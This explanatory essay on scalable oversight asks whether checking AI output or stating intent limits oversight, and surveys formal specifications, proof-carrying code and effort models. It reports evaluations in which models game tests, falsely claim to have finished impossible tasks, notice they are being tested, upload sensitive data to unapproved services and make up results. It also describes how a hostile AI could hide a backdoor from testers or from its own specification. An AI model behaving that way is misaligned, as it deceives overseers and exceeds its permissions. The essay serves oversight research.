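# Research priorities when checking AI work, rather than saying what is wanted, limits oversight

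## What does it mean for checking, not intent, to be the bottleneck?

A person who gives work to an AI system has to say what they want and then find out whether they got it. Both tend to get harder as systems become more capable. Researchers in scalable oversight, the part of AI safety that looks for ways for weaker overseers to judge the work of stronger systems, study both. Intent is what the person wants from the task, whether or not they have put it into words. Checking, or verification, is finding out whether an output does what they wanted. Formal verification is the special case that uses mathematical proof.

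Early writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, focused on intent. The usual worry was that a machine would follow a carelessly worded request literally. If people can say what they want well enough but struggle to check whether they got it, some lines of research become more valuable: tools for writing precise specifications, outputs that come with proofs, automated checkers, the study of a model's internal computations for signs of sabotage, and limits on what an untrusted system can do. Research on having AI systems learn human values becomes somewhat less of a priority. How far priorities should shift depends on whether checking is the bottleneck, meaning that improving it would improve the result most, while improving other factors would change little.

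Suppose a bank asks an AI system to write a cryptographic library, the code that other programs call to encrypt messages and sign documents. The bank asks that the library contain no backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets anyone who knows of it read the encrypted messages. The bank knows what it wants but has very little idea how to check whether the library has a backdoor.

### Unclear goals and hard checks

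Huang (2026), in *Benchmarking real work*, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether a given piece of work achieved it, even when everyone knows the goal. Huang is concerned that benchmark scores may overstate what AI agents can do on ordinary long projects, because people who build benchmarks such as HCAST, a set of software tasks for testing agents, tend to leave out fuzzy tasks, which take a lot of work to grade. Sorting tasks by length does not fix this, because, as *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* points out, a clean two-hour problem and a fuzzy two-hour problem plausibly have different success rates.

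It is a mistake for research funders to lump the two reasons together. A team with an unclear goal needs help working out and writing down what it wants, while one that has a clear goal but no way to check the work needs tests, proofs, or a second system to examine what the first one produced.

The bank's request is not clear yet, because "backdoor" usually implies intent, and faulty code does not show whether its author made the fault on purpose. The bank should ask instead that nobody without the key be able to recover a message with much less work than it takes to attack the published cipher itself. Cryptographers would agree on what that means and would recognise a counterexample if shown one. They would disagree about some edge cases, such as whether a small leak through the library's running time counts, but these disagreements are minor compared with what they agree on. The goal is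 therefore crisp, meaning clear enough that informed people agree on what would count as success, but the task is still fuzzy because nobody can easily check it.

The word "crisp" has different meanings in different papers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, follows the alignment researcher Jan Leike in calling a *task* crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer. By this definition, the library is not a crisp task, and a reader could easily conclude that the bank had not decided what it wanted. A crisp *goal* requires only agreement about what success would be, even if nobody can establish whether it has been achieved.

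Other goals are hard to specify but easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of whether an image contains a bus, which is hard to write down as a rule but easy for a person to judge. Much of this is explained by a distinction that the economist Cunningham (2025) makes in *LLM verification*. Checking takes little effort where human judgement is itself the ground truth, and much more where the truth lies in the world. If the bank wanted a logo that its directors like, it could not state the goal in advance but could check a draft in ten seconds. Whether the library has a hole in it does not depend on what the directors think. Cunningham expects reputation to matter more for properties of the second sort, since buyers who cannot test a product rely on who made it, but a new AI system has little reputation.

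### Why a check can be hard

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts with sudoku, where a solver may try many candidates but a checker only has to look at the finished grid. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Wei also shows how to make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key for a maths competition or a thorough set of test cases for a program. The bank can do this for part of its problem, because standard ciphers have published inputs with known correct outputs, and a computer can run the library against them in seconds.

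Passing these tests shows that the library encrypts correctly on the tested inputs. The claim that it has no backdoor covers every input, including one that a hostile author picked because no tester would think of it. If the weakness is triggered only by a single secret 128-bit value, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values to check. A tester who tried a trillion of them at random every second for a year would cover about one part in ten billion billion. Testing therefore works well for finding accidental bugs, which are scattered without regard to the tester, but badly for finding weaknesses that someone has hidden from testers.

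Leike argues that for most work people care about, evaluation is easier than generation. Buying the smartphone you prefer, for example, is much easier than building one. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he grants that cryptography is an exception, since encrypting a message is far easier than breaking the encryption. A listener at that talk replied that digital signatures are easier to check than to forge, because anyone can verify a signature that only the holder of the secret key could have produced. Both are right, since the same mathematics makes some things easy to check and others, including backdoors, easy to hide. Leike wants to know whether the exceptions cover the tasks that overseers of AI will face. They may cover checking code from a possibly hostile author.

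The most common reason a check is hard is that it takes a lot of work. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Huang's rule of thumb for benchmark tasks is that all the grading over a task's lifetime should take about as much effort as having a human do the task once, so if each grading takes 5% of that effort, the task can be graded about twenty times. A serious audit of a cryptographic library could easily take more work than writing the library did. But money and faster tools can help with this kind of difficulty, which makes it the most tractable.

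Other checks are slow. In Wei's example, anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits a population. Some slow questions, such as forecasts, resolve on a set date, but the question of whether the library has a backdoor does not. A thief with a backdoor has every reason to use it rarely and quietly, so ten years without a known breach would not show that the library is clean.

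Other checks are unsafe to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note first written for the Alignment Team at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but patients may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but may not predict what happens in a body. The bank has the same choice. It can put the library into live payment systems and see whether money disappears, or it can hire people to attack a copy in a closed laboratory and learn whether those people could find the hole.

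Griffin's own subject is research on AI itself, and the argument contrasts alignment research with economically productive work. Someone training an AI system for productive work can reward it for the value of a pretend trading account, then of a real one, then of a whole company. Griffin observes that the risk rises gradually with each step, and that even the last might give a reckless firm several rounds of feedback. The answers to vague questions, such as whether a research idea is any good, eventually show up in benchmark scores. Alignment research may have no such gradual steps, because nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then adjust the weights. The safe substitute is to reward work that looks good to human evaluators, which is suspect for its own reasons. How bad this is depends on how much today's experimental work on alignment carries over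 to far more capable systems, and on whether capability arrives smoothly or in jumps. Researchers dispute both. If capability arrives smoothly, they could learn something about each generation from the small failures of the one before.

The worst cause is systematic misjudgement. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task "hard to supervise" when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted on poor evidence. Reviewers usually know when they have not carried out a check because it is expensive, slow or dangerous, but a reviewer who misjudges the work thinks the matter is settled. The bank's auditor reads tidy code with sensible comments, sees nothing wrong, and approves it. This is false acceptance, where a check passes a bad output, and hiring five more auditors with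 the same training would do little to prevent it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written alignment research would be full of such undetected errors even if no system meant any harm.

### Two imaginary tools

The bank can find out which problem it has by imagining two perfect tools. The first writes a complete statement of what the bank wants, including wishes that nobody there has thought to mention, but does not help check whether a piece of code satisfies that statement. The second correctly determines whether any piece of code meets the goal as the bank wrote it, but ignores anything the bank left out.

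The restriction on the second tool matters because a checker that judged code against everything the bank wants, written or unwritten, would include the first tool and so would win every comparison.

Checking is the bottleneck in the bank's project because a perfect checker would prevent more of the possible failures than a perfect statement of what the bank wants. A perfect statement would improve the existing text slightly, by specifying which timing leaks count and which old systems the library has to support. The bank still couldn't tell whether the code contained a security hole, so a backdoor, the failure it fears most, would be as likely as before. With a perfect checker, the bank might still get a library that is awkward to use or lacks a feature somebody forgot to request, but it would not get a backdoor.

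*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) describes a case where intent is the bottleneck. An owner gives an AI agent $10,000 to build an app that brings in $100,000 a year. The goal takes one sentence to state, and anyone can check it by reading the accounts. But a perfect checker of that goal would approve an app that is legally grey, one that collapses in its sixth month, or one for a market the owner cannot support, and the owner would be unhappy with any of them. People discover such preferences when they see a proposal that offends them. Lahiri, who studies program verification, thinks software in general is more like the app than the library, with intent as the main gap.

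The functions of the two tools also overlap. Engineers can derive tests from a precise statement of what is wanted, and a reliable checker lets an AI system keep trying until something passes, so the person has less to explain. Measuring the bottleneck requires deciding how to count that second effect, and the ranking is sensitive to this choice.

### Liang's model of human effort

Liang treats a task as a sequence of $E$ small decisions and adds up the human effort $H$ that they require when an AI agent does the work:

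$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

The novelty fraction $\nu$ is the share of decisions where the agent cannot reliably predict what the human wants, so the human has to specify it. The other three terms are the human effort per decision, measured relative to the effort of specifying one novel decision: $c_v$ for checking the output, $c_c$ for correcting errors, and $c_d$ for breaking the task into pieces that an agent can handle (decomposition). Unless all four terms fall to zero, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, and better agents change only the slope. Liang compares this result to Amdahl's law, under which the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits how much extra processors help.

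Invented numbers for the bank show how to find a bottleneck with the model. Let $\nu = 0.05$, because cryptographic standards settle nearly everything and the agent knows them, and let $c_v = 0.40$, because auditors must check the code carefully. Halving the effort of checking saves 0.20 units per decision, while halving novelty saves 0.025, an eighth as much. Over 2,000 decisions, the savings are 400 units of effort and 50 units, respectively. The other two terms do not affect the comparison because the model adds them separately.

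Liang's simulations use different numbers, with $c_v$ at 0.05, or 0.02 for the most capable agent, and $\nu$ ranging from 0.1 to 0.8. Because these settings assume that novelty outweighs checking, the results show what follows if checking takes little effort, but not which of the two is larger in practice.

He also considers what happens as automatic checking improves. Following a distinction that he credits to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, he adds a variable $v$, verifiability, which runs from 0 (no automatic check exists) to 1 (a machine can check everything), and gives effort per decision as

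$$\frac{H}{E} = \nu(1 - 0.8v) + 0.05(1 - v) + 0.02$$

The 0.8 is the rate at which the agent corrects itself when it has an automatic check to work against, and the 0.02 is a fixed coordination cost. Starting from $\nu = 0.3$, the formula gives these values:

| Change | $\nu$ | $v$ | Effort per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Half of outputs' correctness checkable automatically | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
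| Novelty halved | 0.15 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Perfect automatic checking | 0.3 | 1 | 0.08 |
| No novelty at all | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

Halfway improvements to checking and novelty reduce effort by nearly the same amount, and so do complete ones. Perfect checking lowers effort from 0.37 to 0.08 and halving novelty lowers it only to 0.22, but that compares a complete improvement with a partial one. With this formula, a perfect checker beats a perfect grasp of intent only when $\nu$ is below 0.25. The bank's $\nu$ is 0.05, well below that.

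Perfect checking reduces effort by 0.29 at $\nu = 0.3$, but only 0.05 of that comes from the checking term. The other 0.24 comes from the novelty term, which shrinks because the agent can use the automatic check to find the right answer by trial and error. Yet Liang also writes that verification lowers $c_v$ and $c_c$ and leaves $\nu$ alone, because knowing whether an output is correct does not reveal what the correct output is. On this strict reading, effort under perfect checking is 0.32, four times the figure on the generous reading. Trial and error does replace explanation where the checker captures the goal, as a good test suite does, so the generous reading suits the library. It cannot supply a preference that nobody gave the checker, so the strict reading suits the app.

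Liang sees novelty as the lasting limit. He thinks machines will take over checking wherever the criteria are clear, while humans will still have to supply the intent behind anything new. For familiar work, however, one of his simulations suggests that checking becomes nearly all the remaining effort as agents get better at guessing what people want. The simulation varied how much of the human's intent the agent could infer without being told. Effort per decision was 1.05 when the agent inferred none of it and 0.06 when it inferred 99%, and checking accounted for 0.05 of that 0.06.

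The model's largest omission is errors that nobody notices. In the simulation with $\nu = 0.3$ and a mid-grade agent, the agent gets about 24.5% of the decisions it attempts wrong, each error takes 2 units of effort to repair, and repairs account for 0.49 of the total effort of 0.84. The human therefore repairs every error, though looking for them takes only 0.05 units per decision. Liang in effect assumes that checking takes almost no effort and never fails. If the human overlooked one error in ten, measured effort would *fall* to about 0.79 because there would be fewer repairs, so worse checking would look like an improvement.

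Liang's equation omits the expected harm from missed errors, which is the error rate times the share of errors that checking misses times the harm each one does. If checking misses one error in ten, this term exceeds all the human effort in the model once a missed error does harm worth some thirty-odd units, where one unit is the effort of specifying a single decision. A backdoor in a bank's encryption does more harm than that. For work of this kind, the case for checking rests much more on false acceptance than on reviewers' hours.

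### How realistic the assumption is

Studies of programmers show that something other than writing code limits output, but they don't show clearly what it is. Liang collects several. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on code they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools. The tools made them 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, though the developers believed they had been 20% faster. In a Google survey of about 39,000 professionals, teams that used AI more tended to deliver slightly less software, and what they delivered was less stable: for every 25% increase in adoption, throughput was 1.5% lower and stability 7.2% lower. Liang attributes the METR result to high novelty, but the developers could equally have spent the extra time reading and checking what the tools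 produced, which he also mentions. The tools have also improved a great deal since then. METR tried a follow-up in 2026, but the experiment became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI.

How developers train these systems gives a better reason to take the assumption seriously. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His conditions for verifiability include agreement on what a good solution is, which is the crisp goal again, and checks that are fast, can be run in bulk and track quality closely. Karpathy similarly argues that conventional programs automate what people can specify, while trained systems automate what people can verify. If they are right, an AI system will become very good at making the library pass its tests. Such training does not directly reward the absence of a backdoor, because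 no test measures it.

Tests of recent models also give some direct evidence that a clear goal does not guarantee honest work. Anthropic gave its Claude models coding tasks that have no honest solution and counted how often they tried to cheat the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 45% of the time by default, according to a table that *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces from Anthropic's system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks). Bowkis and colleagues cite the same figure. OpenAI's system card for *GPT-5.5* reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that the model lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, against 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive behaviour on Apollo's other tests of covert action.

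These rates come from tasks that the testers knew were impossible, so they could catch every false claim. The rates are weak evidence of how often the models cheat on tasks that can be done. In 22.1% of Apollo's samples, GPT-5.5's output also included an at least moderately clear remark that it might be in an alignment test, and a model may behave differently when it identifies a task as a test.

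The Claude figures are some evidence against the view that checking is the whole problem. When Anthropic added an instruction not to cheat, Opus 4.7's cheating rate dropped from 45% to 12.5%. Stating the intent more plainly removed nearly three quarters of the failures, as one would expect if intent were the bottleneck. But the effect depends heavily on the model. The same kind of instruction reduced the rate of the previous model, Opus 4.6, only from 45% to 37.5%. When a model still cheats after being plainly told not to, an overseer can do no more to clarify the intent than repeat the instruction.

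Figures from real use are much lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* reports that GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in agentic coding, where the model carries out a whole job rather than suggesting lines. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 0.25% of coding tasks drawn from OpenAI's own staff, the version named Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to overeagerness to complete the task. At one task in 400, a reviewer will get used to finding nothing, but a team that gave the model 2,000 tasks would still have about five such incidents.

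## What would better tools for writing specifications contribute?

The bank can run quick tests on its library only because the cipher's publishers wrote down some correct outputs. A computer can't check whether code gives the right result until somebody writes down what that result is. A specification is a precise, checkable statement of what an output must do, and much software has none beyond a few tests. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that verification tools have matured over decades but now go unused for lack of specifications. He wants AI systems to help turn informal requests into checkable statements.

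His first example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. A language model typically writes the first program. It runs without errors and looks fine, so a user who wanted [1,3,4] may not notice the problem for some time.

### From single tests to whole languages

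Lahiri describes four kinds of specification, which differ in how much of a program's behaviour they specify. The simplest is a test, which pairs an input with its expected output. The test "[1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4]" shows which meaning the user had in mind, but it specifies the output for only that one list.

A code contract is a condition that the program checks while it runs. Lahiri writes two for the user who wants [1,3,4]: every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. These contracts apply to any list, but they slow the program down and catch an error only when it happens. They exclude [1,2,3,4], as Lahiri intended, but also allow [1,1,3,4], so a function meant to remove duplicates could add one and still meet its contract.

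Logical contracts state such conditions in a language like Dafny or Verus. Before the program runs, a verifier tries to prove that it meets them for every possible input. These contracts take more skill to write. The most complete specifications are written in domain-specific languages, small notations for one kind of program, and a compiler can produce the code from them. Lahiri and his colleagues built a system called 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a language for describing data formats. A compiler then turns the descriptions into parsers, the code that reads incoming messages. It has produced parsers for 20 network formats.

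The bank would gain most from a logical contract, which can require the library's output to equal the published cipher's for every key and every message. Tests would almost certainly miss a weakness that only a single secret input triggers, but a proof that the library meets the contract would rule it out.

However, the contract does not cover running time, so a library can meet it in full and still leak the key through small differences in timing. It also does not cover how the library generates keys. A generator whose keys the author can predict will satisfy any contract about their length and format. A hostile author who has read the contract would put the weakness in the timing or the key generation.

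### Sound and complete specifications

The bank would still need a way to tell whether its contract is any good. In the earlier *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), Lahiri points out that checking a program against a specification can be mechanical, but no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches what the user meant. The user's intent is informal, so a proof has no formal statement of it to start from.

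Tests can still give partial evidence of whether a specification is faithful, meaning that it allows exactly the behaviour the user wanted. A faithful specification is both sound (it allows all correct behaviour) and complete (it rejects all incorrect behaviour), though logicians use these two words differently.

To measure these properties, Lahiri takes a set $T$ of inputs $i$ with correct outputs $o$. A specification $S$ is sound on $T$ if it accepts every pair $(i, o)$. For completeness, he replaces each correct output with altered outputs $o'$ and counts how many $S$ rejects:

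$$\text{completeness}(S, T) = \frac{\text{number of altered pairs } (i, o') \text{ that } S \text{ rejects}}{\text{number of altered pairs}}$$

Neither measure needs a program, so the bank could test its specification before anyone writes the code.

Lahiri applies this to a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements that two arrays have in common. If $a$ and $b$ are the arrays and $r$ is the result, the specification requires that $r$ contain no repeats and that

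$$\forall x:\; x \in r \Rightarrow (x \in a \wedge x \in b)$$

Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong". For the arrays [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the correct result is [2,3], which the specification accepts. Of four altered results, it rejects [2,3,4] because 4 is not in the first array, and [2,3,3] because 3 repeats. It accepts [2] and the empty list, so its completeness on these four is 0.5. The empty list passes for any two arrays because a statement about every element of an empty list is automatically true. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore pass verification. Changing the implication $\Rightarrow$ to an equivalence $\Leftrightarrow$ requires every shared element to appear, which raises the score to 1.

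Over the whole evaluation, the automatic measure found three specifications that the human reviewers had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

The score depends on the quality of the test cases. Somebody has to supply the correct outputs, and the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make, which Lahiri considers the harder requirement. Good test cases are even harder to produce when the specification's author is untrusted. If the same AI system wrote the library and its specification, it could exempt one secret input from the contract, and only a test that included that input could reveal the exemption.

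### Asking the person

Only the user knows what they want, so some tools ask them about it. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) evaluates one such tool, TiCoder. It has a language model write several candidate programs and some tests, and looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs. It shows the user one of these inputs with a proposed output and asks whether that output is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder discards the candidates that are inconsistent with the answer.

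TiCoder might propose [2,2] as the common elements of [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. A user who says no has decided that the result should contain each shared number only once, a question they may not have considered before.

In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, according to Lahiri, who worked on the system. They also reported a lower mental load with the tool, and most preferred to work with it.

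This study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the effect was large, and it bears on whether research should prioritize intent or checking. TiCoder asks only about intent, yet it improved developers' ability to check code. Some of the apparent difficulty in checking must therefore come from people not having decided what they were checking for.

TiCoder depends on differences between candidates. If they all reflect the same misreading of the request, the user never gets the question that would expose it. The tool also would not find a backdoor that a hostile model had put into every candidate. Lahiri also notes that generating many candidates becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

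### Can AI systems write the specifications?

Asking people about every detail takes time, so the obvious next step is to let a language model write the specification. In an encouraging early test on real bugs from large Java projects, conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an older automatic tool had missed.

But a model that writes a specification usually sees the code as well as the request, and the code may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied this case in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026), using 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They asked three models to write a specification from the problem description and the program, without telling them whether the program was correct. A verifier then checked the program against the specification.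 If the specification is faithful, a wrong program should fail this check.

| Model | Wrong programs given a faithful specification | Wrong programs passed: specification copied the error | Wrong programs passed: specification too weak | Wrong programs with an unclassifiable specification | Correct programs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 27 | 6 | 303 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.6% | 48 | 35 | 82 | 14.6% |
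| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.3% | 36 | 33 | 116 | 15.6% |

Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a faithful specification. Many of the others failed verification anyway, for example because the specification was wrong or did not parse. When a wrong program passed, the specification had more often copied the program's error than been too weak to detect it. For DeepSeek the difference is only 36 to 33, so the evidence for this pattern comes mainly from the two OpenAI models. A copied error is probably also harder for a reviewer to spot, because the specification is detailed and agrees with the code.

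An overseer will want to know how likely a program that passes is to be correct. GPT-5.5's specifications passed 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the wrong ones. In a batch where half the programs are wrong, about one in eight of those that pass would be wrong, compared with about one in three for DeepSeek. Most of the correct programs would fail, and the bank would have to deal with those too.

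These figures may understate what the models can do. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. They also could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, often because these were too complex for their method. If all 303 were faithful, GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications would rise from 26% to 60%. But the figures may overstate how well the models would handle ordinary software requirements, which are longer and less clear than contest problems.

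Hiding the code from the model would stop it from copying the code's errors, but the verifier also needs details about loops and memory that are hard to supply without the code. When the models were given only the description and the function's signature (its name, inputs and output type), correct programs passed 9% of the time, half as often as when the models were also given the code, and no program with nested loops passed. When the model worked out the requirements first and then revised its specification using the verifier's feedback, the share of faithful specifications for wrong programs rose only from 25% to 29%.

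Wang and colleagues also report that a method without formal specifications judged programs more accurately. In HoarePrompt, a language model describes in plain language what is true at each step of the program, then decides whether the program meets the request. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and wrong programs, was 0.79, compared with 0.27 for the best formal method and 0.5 for random guessing. The formal score is so low because rejecting a wrong program counted as a success only if the specification was faithful. If only the verdicts are counted, GPT-5.5's specifications in the table score about 0.61. HoarePrompt still did much better with the same model, scoring 0.91 on a subset of the programs.

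### Why the success rates disagree

Other studies report very different figures. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 59.0% to 86.6% on VERINA, a benchmark of tasks in the proof language Lean. Their system first splits a request into small requirements. For example, it splits "Find the most frequent element" into a requirement that the list not be empty, a requirement about frequency, and a rule for ties. The system then writes tests for each requirement and records which requirement each test belongs to. When a test fails, the model repairs only the clause concerned. Once every test passes, the model looks for new tests that would break the specification.

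Much of the gain comes from keeping a record of the requirements. With tests but no such record, Opus 4.5 reached 73.8%, and a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, fell from 29.3% to 20.9%.

This is the best evidence that models can learn to write good specifications, but the task is easier than Wang and colleagues'. The model works from the description, with no faulty program to copy, and success means passing the benchmark's hidden tests. The expected answers in the system's own tests come from a program written by a language model, so if that program and the specification share a misreading, only the hidden tests could reveal it.

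Low scores can also understate how well models write specifications. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 164 tasks in Rocq, another proof language, and the best scored 28.05%. To score, a specification had to come with a proof that it accepted each correct output, and tasks had about 756 correct outputs on average. Even specifications written by human experts passed this stage only 30.49% of the time, so much of the apparent failure was difficulty in finding proofs.

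Nair, Liu and colleagues ran into a related problem in October 2026, when they evaluated specifications that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for 350 Lean tasks (*Beyond Type-checking*, 2026). Most of the specifications were well formed, though that is little evidence that they were correct. On the tasks with usable tests, 469 specifications did not pass, but for 357 of them the evaluation software had reported an error. The evaluation therefore does not provide a reliable estimate of how many specifications were faithful.

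Their more useful result comes from specifications they built by hand. A contract usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which describes the outputs it allows for those inputs. Nair and colleagues took the requirement "given any integer $x$, return a larger integer $y$" and changed one part at a time:

| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
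|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $y > x$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | $y \geq x$ | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| None | $y = x + 1$ | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| $x > 0$ | $y > x$ | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Never true | $y > x$ | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The contract in the last row scores perfectly on outputs but covers no inputs. Any program satisfies it, including one that deletes the user's files, because it sets requirements only for a case that never arises. An evaluator who tested only the outputs would approve it.

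This failure also occurs outside constructed examples. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), which Lahiri co-wrote, examined 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications of Java methods. Some came from Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates and deletes whatever the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. Of Houdini's accepted specifications with a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that ruled out every valid input. Houdini also had the highest verifier acceptance rate.

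Language models wrote most of the other specifications. Of the specifications the verifier accepted, 22.7% had no postcondition, and 5.6% came with code that the model had changed, so the verifier had approved a different program. Only 35.6% both allowed at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. Most of the models were old, but a high acceptance rate does not show that specifications are good, whichever model wrote them.

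Misu and colleagues then gave coding agents, as they worked, separate scores for the soundness and completeness of each part of the contract. On tests the agents had not seen, the share of tasks for which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote adequate specifications rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, improved from 52% to 62% on the easier benchmark, but the share of its specifications that the verifier accepted fell from 86% to 74% because stronger guarantees are harder to prove. Current agents can evidently write better specifications than they do when a verifier's approval is their only feedback.

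### Where the difficulty goes

Let $W$ be the set of behaviours the bank wants, $S$ the set that its specification allows, and $P$ the set that the program can show. The bank hopes that $P \subseteq W$. With a specification, it can establish this in two steps:

$$P \subseteq S \quad \text{and} \quad S \subseteq W \quad \text{together give} \quad P \subseteq W$$

A verifier can check that a program does only what its specification allows ($P \subseteq S$). Nobody can prove that the specification allows only what people want ($S \subseteq W$), because $W$ exists only in people's heads, so this part of the checking problem is a question about intent. The specification for common elements failed this second condition because it allowed the empty list, and a contract with an impossible precondition fails it completely because it allows any behavior.

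The formula also shows which defects are dangerous. A specification that is too strict wastes effort by rejecting good programs, but it still satisfies $S \subseteq W$, so it lets no bad ones through. False acceptance comes from specifications that are incomplete or cover too few inputs, which verifiers approve most readily.

Tools for writing specifications become more valuable when checking is the bottleneck, because a machine cannot take over any of the checking without a specification $S$. Lahiri says the bottleneck is the "intent gap", the distance between what a user means and what a program does. That gap includes the failure to check the program as well as the failure to explain what is wanted, so his position is closer to the view that checking is the bottleneck than his wording suggests.

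The bank is still better off, because it would struggle to judge what thousands of lines of cryptographic code do but can judge much better what it wants from them. It also has to settle the specification only once, however many versions of the code an AI system submits.

The argument that the remaining problem is small has some merit, because a page of specification is much easier to review than a whole library. Lahiri reports that one well-chosen class invariant, a condition that must always hold for a whole module, can replace hundreds of conditions on separate functions. The bank's contract for its cipher fits in a sentence if the published standard supplies the definitions.

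But the specification that the experts rated "strong" was two lines long. Nair and colleagues found another short one that was wrong, in a benchmark's answer key. It was supposed to define the area of a triangle, but because of how its conditions nest, it restricts the result only when the base is zero. A function that returned 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3 could satisfy it. Specifications can also be longer than code. One of the Rocq tasks, sorting every third element of a list and leaving the rest alone, can be done in three lines of Python, but its specification takes more than a dozen.

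Keeping a specification short doesn't help much with this kind of error, because every line of an incomplete specification may be true. It is true, for instance, that shared elements have to come from both arrays. A reviewer who checks the lines one by one will approve them all, and will find the defect only by imagining a wrong output that satisfies every line. People are bad at this, but a computer can generate thousands of such outputs and show the reviewer a few. The TiCoder result suggests that people judge concrete cases like these well. If funders have to choose, tools that show which wrong outputs a specification allows are a better investment than tools that write more specifications.

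Even these tools would miss some of what the bank cares about. A library that leaks its key through timing still returns the correct output every time, so no altered output would show the bank that its contract leaves out running time, and someone there would still have to think of it.

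## When can an output come with a proof that it is correct?

Once the bank has a specification $S$, it has to find out whether the library's code $P$ does only what $S$ allows. The bank can require the system that wrote $P$ to supply a formal proof that $P$ satisfies $S$, instead of relying on auditors to find a hidden weakness. The bank then runs a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Necula developed this idea in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) so that a computer could safely run programs from untrusted sources. If the checker accepts the proof, the system's motives no longer matter for anything that $S$ covers.

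### How the handover works

A proof can take a lot of work to find and very little to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use the example of the polynomial $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, which is never negative when $x \geq -1$. To prove this, someone has to notice that

$$p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$$

A checker then only has to multiply out the brackets, compare the result with the original, and apply three rules: a square is never negative, $x+1$ is not negative when $x \geq -1$, and the product of two non-negative numbers is not negative. None of this takes insight. If the author writes $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ by mistake, the product is a different polynomial and the checker rejects the proof.

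Proofs about code are much longer but work the same way. The bank writes $S$ in a formal language and stores it where the AI system can't change it. The system writes the program and the proof. The bank's own software then generates the statement to be proved from $S$ and the program, for instance that the program's output equals the published cipher's for every key and every message. The bank has to produce this statement itself, because otherwise the system could supply a valid proof of something else. The checker accepts or rejects the proof. The bank then compiles the checked code itself rather than accepting a binary from the system.

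Websites that take proofs from the public need similar precautions. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes a platform for open research problems where anyone can submit a proof in Lean. The platform builds the theorem from its own stored copy, runs each check in a fresh container with no network connection, and allows only three standard axioms. The limit on axioms matters because Lean lets an author add any statement as an axiom without proving it, and a contradictory axiom can be used to prove anything. The platform issues a receipt for a submission that passes the check, but does not mark the problem as solved, because the stored statement might differ from the problem people had in mind.

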